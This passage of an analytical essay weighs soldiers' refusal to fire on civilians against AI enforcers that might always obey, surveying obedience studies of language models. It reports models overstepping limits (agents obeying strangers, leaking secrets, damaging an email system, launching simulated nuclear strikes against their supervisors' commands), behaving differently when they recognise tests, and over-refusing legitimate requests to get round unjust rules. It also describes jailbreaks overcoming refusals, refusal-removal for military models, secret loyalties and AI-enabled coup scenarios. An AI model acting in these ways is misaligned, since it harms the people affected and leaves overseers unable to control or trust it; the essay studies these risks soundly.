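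Some respondents said they would confront their superiors, while others imagined creating diversions, going absent or "becoming violently ill". Illness resembles the excuses of German policemen who let the shooting continue without them. Carpenter and her co-author cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that refusers are most effective when they openly stand up for what they are doing.

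Myanmar's army suggests that soldiers' behaviour can differ greatly from their attitudes. An officer who defected soon after the coup guessed that as many as three-quarters of soldiers opposed the crackdown, according to The Conversation. He had reason to exaggerate, but even if only a quarter opposed it, the great majority of them stayed in the army. In surveys, soldiers say what they would do alone, but in a real unit much depends on what each soldier thinks the others will do.

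### Whether interests can explain a mutiny

Gallopin, the sociologist who studied Tunisia's mutiny, thinks that explanations based on interests are convincing mainly in hindsight. Once a ruler has fallen, it is easy to see what his officers gained by abandoning him. During the uprising, the officers don't know who will win, and they have built their careers on discipline. Gallopin says such explanations leave out how officers' views of their own interests change during a crisis.

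He also argues that people underestimate how much soldiers dislike mass killing. When the riot police fail, a ruler has to call on reserves who carry live ammunition and have no training with crowds. Obeying may then mean killing tens or hundreds of innocent people, and even men experienced in repression often find that deeply unpleasant. An officer who notices that his colleagues are troubled begins to wonder whether they will obey, and then whether he should. On this account, conscience can weaken an army even if hardly anyone would refuse for reasons of conscience alone.

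This is a good account of how scruples and calculation combine, but soldiers who are unsure where their interests lie may still be pursuing them, for example by trying to guess which side will win. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of Gallopin's research, soldiers want to avoid bloodshed, which includes both killing citizens and fighting other units. A soldier who avoids a gunfight with his comrades is also protecting himself.

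Low pay can't explain what Thompson did at My Lai, and neither can a guess about who would win, because nobody there thought the American government was about to fall.

### When the motive matters

Soldiers' reasons for refusing to fire on a crowd make no difference to the crowd, but they affect what a ruler must do to regain the soldiers' obedience. The British government won back the sailors at Spithead with a pay rise, and at Invergordon it reduced a planned pay cut from a quarter to a tenth for some sailors. Rulers had to concede more when men feared death. Pétain had to give up large offensives temporarily, and the German admirals never got to fight their battle.

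In the model of the officer deciding whether to fire, money can make refusal less likely. With a punishment of 10 for refusing alone, a dislike of killing worth 6 and a loss of 8 for firing when the others refuse, he refuses if he sees more than a one-in-three chance that they will. Suppose the ruler promises a bonus worth 6 to anyone who fires, to be paid if the regime survives. The officer now refuses only if he thinks that chance is above 10/18, or about 56 percent. An officer whose dislike of killing is worth more than 16 will still refuse whatever he expects the others to do. The bonus is also worthless to anyone who is sure that the regime will fall, so it is least effective when the ruler most needs loyalty.

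If bribes won't persuade soldiers to act against their conscience, a ruler can often use other men instead. Myanmar's generals lost thousands of soldiers and police, many of whom seem to have left for moral reasons, and forced others to serve in their place.

Self-interest gives soldiers a reason to refuse mainly when the victims are dangerous to attack or the ruler looks likely to lose. It gives them no reason to spare unarmed villagers under a government that nobody expects to fall, because killing them is safe and may even bring loot or promotion. Those villagers have to hope that enough soldiers think the killing is wrong and refuse to do it.

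## Tests of whether AI systems carry out harmful orders

Villagers who survive only if the men sent to kill them refuse on grounds of conscience would be worse off facing machines that never refused. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems refuse harmful orders, mostly by giving written orders to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Refusal rates vary so much from test to test that no single figure describes how obedient these systems are.

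### The same order for people and machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same instructions to cheat in a die-rolling game. Players watch ten rolls and report each number. They earn one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so reporting only sixes earns the most.

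The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report for them. Another 975 people served as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. The machine agents were GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In a second experiment, agents had to declare someone's earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross.

When instructed to cheat outright, people complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time across the two experiments. The models complied about 95 percent of the time in the dice game and 60 percent in the tax game. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, so differences in wording don't explain it.

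This is good evidence that the models had much less resistance to cheating than people did, but it is weaker evidence about soldiers. The human agents were reading a few words from a stranger, nobody supervised them in person, and refusing cost them at most 50 cents. Milgram's participants obeyed at much higher rates when a man in a technician's coat told them to go on. The gap between people and machines would probably be narrower in a military setting.

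Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest by adding one of three messages. The mildest said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the next said that misreporting the die is dishonest, and the last said "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the dice game, all six combinations of message and position worked on GPT-4. The other three models still cheated most of the time unless the outright ban came at the end of the request. This limits the ban's use as a safeguard, because a user who wants the model to cheat is unlikely to add it.

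These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But we can't assume newer models refuse more, because GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the guardrails.

The people giving the orders also behaved differently when they delegated to a machine. In an earlier experiment with 597 participants, 95 percent were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they could instead set a machine's dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The officers in Moscow in 1991 distrusted superiors who wouldn't put an order in writing, but a person who turns a dial to "profit" can order a machine to cheat without saying so.

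### Milgram's experiment with language models

Hurting someone is much more serious than cheating at dice for a few cents. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in the position of Milgram's teacher. A simple program played the experimenter and the learner from a script, and the model had to work through twelve shock buttons. Each reply had to begin with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". When a model refused, the program told it to continue, up to five times in a session, and the session ended if the model still refused.

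They ran each model 30 times in each of eight versions, for a total of 2,640 sessions. For three of those versions, the table shows the number of sessions out of 30 in which each model gave the last shock.

| Model | Closest to Milgram's version | Model's own comments deleted | Program answers every other turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 27 |
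| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.5-Air (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 330 | 65 | 105 | 101 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock, which is true if each model is judged by its most obedient session. The totals are less alarming. In the version closest to Milgram's, the eleven models gave the final shock in 20 percent of sessions, and three of them accounted for 63 of the 65 cases. A different choice of eleven models could easily have halved or doubled the rate.

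The second column of results is more worrying. In these sessions, the program deleted the model's comments on its choices and kept only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE" in the record that the model read before its next reply. Unlike Milgram's participants, who could remember objecting, the model could no longer see any objections it had written. DeepSeek-V3, which had never given the last shock when its comments were kept, now gave it in 18 of 30 sessions. Software that runs a model through a long task often shortens the record like this to save money.

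In the third version, the program answered every other turn itself and recorded the answer as the model's own. More sessions reached the last shock, perhaps because the models tended to continue a pattern they found in the record. But each model also had half as many chances to refuse. Threatening to shut the model down made almost no difference: 61 sessions reached the end with the threat and 65 without it.

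A model's refusal has no effect unless the software around the model is built to recognise it. Some refusals failed because the model refused in its own words without beginning the reply with "REFUSE". The program discarded these replies and asked again, and sometimes the model then pressed the button.

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa got a much higher rate. He and his colleagues ran the experiment 80 times with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, and 79 percent of the runs went to 450 volts, according to Calcalist's interview with him, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. If a model refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This removed one reason to refuse, and may also have made the exercise look more like fiction.

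After the experiment, the models Ben-Zion tested rated the stronger shocks as less moral, and he concludes that they understood what they were doing and obeyed anyway. The ratings show that the models could rank the shocks correctly, but not that they had treated the learner as a real person. A model that took the experiment for fiction could have given the same ratings.

Milgram's experiment is also an unusually bad one to repeat with a language model, because the model's training data describes the experiment and its results many times. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) examines this problem in several classic psychology experiments and reports effects that appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Recognizing Milgram's experiment could raise a model's rate of obedience, because participants in these accounts usually obey, or lower it, because most accounts treat obedience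 as shameful.

Other researchers have put models into a hierarchy instead of using famous experiments. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one model make an unsafe request of another and varied which of them had the higher status. Models in the subordinate role were more likely to comply. According to Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, they were also easier to persuade. One would expect the same pattern in an army, but the requests came from a general list of things models should decline, which includes telling a dirty joke.

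### War crimes and help for dictators

Models refuse much more often when an order is openly criminal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 requests to violate the laws of war, for example by advising on how to target civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 98 percent. In the dice game of Köbis and colleagues, models with the same names carried out 98 percent of the instructions to cheat.

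The most likely explanation is that developers train their models to refuse requests that are clearly about killing civilians and put much less effort into training them on dice. If so, a model's refusals depend on which requests its developer anticipated and on how plainly the request is worded. Orders used in real repression are seldom worded so plainly. An official who wants to arrest the organisers of a strike might only ask for a list of the people who phoned each other most often last week.

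*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's prohibit the erosion of civic participation. But if a president postpones an election during a war, a model that sees only his office's correspondence would have trouble telling whether he is acting lawfully or ending democracy.

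Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* gives some idea of whether models follow such rules. It asked models to help build a system of mass surveillance and repression, spread strategic disinformation, and search user data for a company's critics so the company could target them. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from blunt demands to innocuous-looking requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the blunt requests, while Grok and DeepSeek refused relatively few.

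*The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post about a later set of results, reports that the test now covers 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reportedly refused 91 percent of requests, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. If those figures are right, a ruler refused by one model could use another. The post also argues that training a model to refuse a dictator makes it useless for ordinary work. The refusal rates can't show this, because a model that refuses 91 percent of a dictator's requests may refuse very few from anyone else.

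*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025), which used a larger set of requests, had similar results. Its 585 prompts cover surveillance, political manipulation, disinformation and similar harms in 34 countries. The research group EuroSafe AI reports that GPT-4.1 had the highest refusal rate of the 15 models tested, at about 85 percent. Open-weight models did far worse under prompts designed to break down their refusals. Pandey and colleagues found that these prompts succeeded 97 to 98 percent of the time in some areas, such as rewriting history.

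All of these tests judge a model by what it writes. That may be a fair test of an AI clerk, whose work is writing, but a system that controls cameras or weapons has to act over days or weeks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act on their own, warns that a model could give good answers on a test of moral judgement and still behave badly when given a job.

### Refusals that help the ruler

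A refusal can also protect a government from its citizens, so a model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how four Chinese models handled requests about China and about foreign countries. DeepSeek refused 90 percent of the requests about China and 11 percent of the others. Kimi refused 85 and 11 percent, Qwen 71 and 13, and Doubao 99 and 61. The models could answer such questions, and refused mainly when the answer concerned China's government.

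Western models have a milder form of the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used models, including those of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board couldn't say whether the developers had intended this.

Models also tend to refuse to help people get round rules, whoever made them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 versions of language models with requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by somebody with no right to impose them. The share of requests they helped with ranged from 8 percent for one version of GPT-5.4 to 58 percent for Grok-4. In more than half the cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but they often refused to help anyway. A model like this might refuse to help a family slip past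 a checkpoint as well as refusing to plan a massacre.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that developers should build machines that disobey when appropriate, using the guide dog as an example. A trained dog won't step into the road in front of a car even if its owner tells it to. An AI enforcer would need much more than the dog's ability to disobey for its owner's safety, because it would have to protect people its owner wants to hurt.

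### How easily refusal and obedience fail

A model that refuses a request may comply when asked another way. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also measured how often a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions, overcame a model's earlier refusal. In English, jailbreaks overcame 8 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's refusals and 64 percent of GPT-5.5's. In Chinese, they overcame 32 percent of Claude's. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, held 126,000 conversations with three recent models and found that well-known techniques for persuading people made the models comply more often.

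A government that controls its own copy of a model can modify it to refuse less often. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusal as a defect to be removed. It detects refusals with a list of words and phrases that includes "sorry", "I can't", "lawful", "moral" and "danger". An army has good reasons for wanting fewer refusals, since a medic who asks about blast wounds needs an answer. But a method that stops a model from refusing the medic may also stop it from refusing an order to shell a hospital.

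AI systems' obedience is unreliable too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with AI agents and trying to mislead them. The agents obeyed strangers who had no authority over them and gave those strangers confidential information. They also damaged an email system in a failed attempt to delete a secret. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This kind of disobedience does not come from conscience, and a machine that exceeds its orders could hurt more people than its ruler intended.

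## What obedient AI enforcers would change

Today's AI systems sometimes refuse orders and sometimes exceed them. People who fear AI-backed dictatorship mostly worry about later systems that could do a soldier's whole job for whoever controlled them. How much such systems would free a ruler depends on what his human enforcers were stopping him from doing.

### A coup without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of this fear in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their premise is that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. They suppose that AI becomes better than the best human experts at weapons design, planning and administration, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. They expect armies to adopt such machines because rival armies will.

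Forethought's researchers don't expect AI to obey a leader slavishly by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. But a president is often the formal head of the armed forces and can argue that military machines should obey him as soldiers do. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it, so a president would only be asking to continue the usual practice. The threat of war would help him, because people would be in a hurry. In one of Forethought's scenarios, designers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict.

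Once enough machines obey one person, he can seize power without persuading anyone. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the forces would be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped him.

The conclusion follows if AI becomes capable and loyal enough, but nobody knows whether or when it will. How much would change also depends on whether human reluctance has been "a crucial check on power", as Forethought believes.

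### The case that little would change

A sceptic can reply that rulers rarely lacked willing men. At Józefów, perfectly obedient machines would only have spared the SS from finding about 125 more policemen. The organisers in Rwanda had far more men available than they needed, and Myanmar's generals replaced their defectors with conscripts. Even coup plotters seem to have found soldiers fairly easily, since Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

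The sceptic can add that much of the danger from AI has little to do with obedience. A system that reads every message and picks out the organisers of a strike would be very useful to an all-human secret police force. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that governments have always left many offences unpunished because they lacked the staff to find them. He fears that AI could bring "perfect enforcement", which would catch even the smallest offence and make civil disobedience impossible. This could happen even if human police still made every arrest.

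This reply is convincing about massacres of a minority under a government that nobody expects to fall. It is much weaker about a mass uprising in a capital, where the ruler needs most of his troops at once and where armies have abandoned rulers in about half the recorded cases. It also has little bearing on established democracies, where coups are very rare. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect other soldiers to be too. The University of Massachusetts survey suggests that he is somewhat too confident about individual soldiers, but a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need so many of them to break the law together that asking another 125 would not make up for those who refused.

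### What a ruler would no longer have to fear

Both sides of this argument talk mostly about conscience, but enforcers have also restrained rulers in other ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Security forces can also refuse particular orders. The paper argues that AI would weaken both restraints, which the table divides into narrower categories.

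| What restrained the ruler | If AI enforcers always obey | What could still restrain him |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious refusal | Gone | Refusal by engineers and any remaining officers |
| Bargaining over pay and power | Gone for soldiers | Bargaining by whoever supplies the machines |
| Uncertainty about who will obey | Much smaller | Faults, misread orders, hacking |
| Leaks and shirking | Shirking gone, leaks rarer | Records that the machines keep |
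| Threat of a coup by his own forces | Gone from the barracks | A takeover by whoever can reprogram the machines |

Losing human enforcers' conscience would probably matter less than people suppose to villagers under a secure government, because conscience seldom saved them. It had more effect indirectly, when some officers' scruples made other officers doubt that the army would fire.

The other four constraints can work even if every enforcer is unscrupulous. British sailors won a pay rise by mutinying, French soldiers forced Pétain to suspend his offensives, and rulers who feared their armies spent heavily on rival forces. Machines don't earn wages or have families in the crowd. A ruler who relied on them could stop worrying about whether the people who used to supply his soldiers were content. Those people would lose the most, since a minority that the ruler had always kept out of the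 army never had this protection.

Rulers also have to give their supporters reasons. Davidson says leaders trying to remove checks on their power today need an ideology that people can rally behind, which makes it hard for them to grab power too openly. Engaged followership implies much the same need, and AI enforcers would remove it. Davidson also describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. He thinks a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people as well.

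The most serious loss may be uncertainty about who will obey. Davidson, following Naunihal Singh, explains military coups much as Gallopin explains mutinies, by what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. When soldiers are unsure, a ruler or plotter can fail despite having plenty of loyal men, as may have happened in Moscow in 1991 and Tunis in 2011. Yazov and Tunisia's president would not have had the same reason to give up if they had known that every unit would obey. Protesters would also know that AI enforcers would obey, and many would stay at home.

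Machines wouldn't deliberately fire past their victims or telephone a colleague to warn him. They would also make secrecy easier. Building an army now takes many people a long time, so Forethought thinks it is virtually impossible to do in secret, but automated factories might make it possible. But Forethought argues in a later post on government use of AI that AI systems are much easier to audit than people, because they record what they do and other systems can search the records for suspicious behaviour. That would help in a country where a court or parliament can demand the records, but not under a dictator who keeps them to himself.

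Autocrats have lost power to coups much more often than to mass protest, so the threat of a coup is probably the constraint they would most like to escape. Their subjects have less reason to value that threat, because coups are a common source of new dictatorships, and most coups in the data on mass uprisings only put another dictator in charge. Generals with no soldiers to command couldn't set up a junta, so an elected government might be safer.

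But the same machines would help an elected leader become a dictator himself. Davidson calls this an executive coup, in which a head of state removes every check on his power, one at a time. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Executive coups have usually been slow because the leader needs judges, legislators and officials to go along. Forethought also fears that a ruler with obedient machines could stay in power indefinitely, whereas a junta always has to worry about other officers.

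The threat of a coup might also move to the people who build the machines. Forethought is very worried about "secret loyalties", meaning AI that appears to serve the state but obeys someone else, such as the head of the company that made it. If most of an army's machines shared one security flaw, a hacker could disable some of them and seize others. A ruler who understood this would have reason to fear his engineers as Stalin feared Yagoda, and he might pay, watch and purge them in the same way.

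*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that machines can't be loyal at all. AI agents don't respond to the reasons that move people, a government can't imprison them, and they can relocate or multiply very quickly. The paper concludes that they could act seditiously against an authoritarian regime. It is right that Stalin's methods wouldn't work on software. But a ruler doesn't need a machine to be loyal in the human sense, only to obey reliably, and engineers may be able to make it do so without threats.

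Rulers can't yet count on AI enforcers to obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A ruler who took such results seriously might keep his human troops for longer. But the people these machines were used against would gain little from this kind of disobedience, because it has nothing to do with sparing anyone.

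### If every soldier were a copy

AI enforcers may not differ from one another as human soldiers do. Kolt expects many AI agents to run on a handful of underlying models, so agents that look separate could share the same quirks and make the same decisions. In an invented example that shows why this matters, a ruler has 100 units and needs 70 of them to obey. The table gives his chance of success when each unit's chance of refusing is 20 percent and when it is 40 percent.

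| How the units decide | 20% chance of refusal | 40% chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit decides independently | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| Ten groups of ten, each group deciding as one | 88% | 38% |
| All units are copies that decide alike | 80% | 60% |
| All units are copies that always obey | 100% | 100% |

When the units decide independently, their scruples have either very little effect or a very large one. At a refusal rate of 20 percent, the ruler can expect 80 units to obey, ten more than the 70 he needs. At 40 percent, he can expect only 60 and almost never gets 70.

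If the units are copies that decide alike, they all obey or all refuse, so the ruler's chance of success is the chance that a single unit obeys. When most troops are willing, copies are a better safeguard than independent units, stopping him one time in five rather than about one time in 160. Copies are much worse when reluctance is more common, because he succeeds 60 percent of the time where independent units would nearly always stop him.

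Human units also influence one another, so real armies fall somewhere between independent units and identical copies. The second row shows one such case, in which units follow each other's example in groups of ten and the ruler needs seven of the ten groups. Influence can be stronger than that, as in Petrograd, where most of the garrison changed sides within about three days of the first successful mutiny.

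Copies would also make it easier for a ruler to find out what his troops will do. A colonel who doubts his regiment has good reason not to say so. The ruler could give one copy the order in a realistic exercise and, if it refused, reword the order or have engineers retrain the model. The test wouldn't be foolproof because AI systems, as Kolt notes, often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. But a ruler who can keep trying until a copy obeys has much better odds than the 60 or 80 percent in the table.

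### When people still hold some of the posts

Rulers who adopt AI enforcers will probably still have human ones for some time. Governments already use AI to assist their staff. Forethought cites reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was involved in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran. People still made up the armed forces in both cases.

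Replacing half an army with machines that always obey could remove most of the protection that human soldiers offer by refusing orders. In the same invented example, suppose such machines take over 50 of the 100 units. The ruler then needs only 20 of the 50 human units to obey. If each of these independently refuses with a probability of 40 percent, his chance of success rises from under 3 percent to over 99 percent. With 70 machine units, he needs no human units.

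The result is very different if people keep the posts that every order must pass through. Suppose all 100 units are obedient machines, but they act on an order only if five officers each approve it. If each officer independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the ruler succeeds only 33 percent of the time. If that chance is 40 percent, he succeeds 8 percent of the time. Even at 20 percent, the five officers restrain him far more than 100 ordinary units did.

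But a ruler can choose five officers much more carefully than he can choose an army. If he finds five who each have only a 2 percent chance of refusing, he succeeds 90 percent of the time. Stalin, who twice replaced the head of his secret police, could presumably have found five who would approve. These posts protect people only if the ruler can't fill them himself, for instance because some of the officers answer to a court or the legislature.

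Forethought proposes arrangements of this kind, such as requiring several senior officers to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, or letting a court veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general would have to go through them to use most of the weapons. Forethought also suggests buying military AI from several developers, so that the machines are less likely to all be copies of one another. Rulers have long divided their armies for their own protection, but these measures would be meant to protect everyone else from the ruler.

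Automation may also leave more people in place than this suggests. Lindsay (2023) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that armies that adopt AI are likely to need more institutional procedures, and that automation can create unmanageable administrative complexity. If he is right, AI enforcers would need a large human staff. But that staff would be a rather weak check, because it would consist of technicians and clerks who never saw a victim, much like the participants in Milgram's experiment who let someone else press the switch.

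### Machines that refuse

Many people would rather give machines something like the conscience soldiers are supposed to have. Law-following AI is one attempt at this. *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains that O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the idea, took it from the law on human agents, such as employees. That law assumes that an agent has his own duty to obey the law, whatever his employer wants. Otherwise an employer could profit from crimes by having others commit them.

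*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that soldiers, too, are supposed to question or refuse orders to harm innocent civilians, and that designers can build AI to decline such orders. It adds that the provider sets the limits and that people often disagree about what they should be. The limits don't always include obeying the law. When Kolt wrote in 2026, that wasn't among the "hard constraints" in the document that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, although Dario Amodei had suggested that every model could be required to have a section of rules that overrides everything else.

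Training the machines to follow the rulings of a court or committee could settle what the law means in a crisis, but Forethought warns that this body could then use them to seize power. If a supreme court declared that it held all the powers of government, soldiers would probably ignore it, but machines trained to defer to it completely would help it carry out a coup. Human enforcers can judge who has a right to command them as well as whether an order is lawful, and that judgement would be hard to write into a rule.

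Forethought more tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A ruler couldn't get around this by changing the criminal law, though he might try declaring protesters foreign agents. The human army alone would be responsible for putting down a rebellion. This would keep human soldiers in the situation where their disobedience has restrained rulers most, an advantage Forethought doesn't stress. The rule wouldn't protect people in other countries.

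The obvious objection is that whoever controls the machines can stop them from refusing orders. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, because a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's consent, and other powerful people would resist. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards first. These are good reasons to build the safeguards in a democracy, which is what Forethought has in mind. The safeguards would do very little for people who already live under a dictator, since he can threaten the company and has no opposition to stop him.

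Even if a ruler could retrain his machines to stop refusing orders, their refusal might still help if the retraining took time. A ruler who had only hours to act, as the tsar's commander did in Petrograd, couldn't wait a week for engineers to finish. But China's leaders had long enough in 1989, and a cautious ruler would have the work done before any protest began. He would still need engineers, who could refuse or warn others, but he would need far fewer of them than he now needs soldiers.

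Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether AI enforcers could still refuse orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No comparable measurement can show in advance how an AI system will behave. The workers who ran to the barracks in Petrograd could see how the soldiers took their news, but a crowd facing machines could not find out whether the machines were still able to refuse until somebody gave the order to fire.
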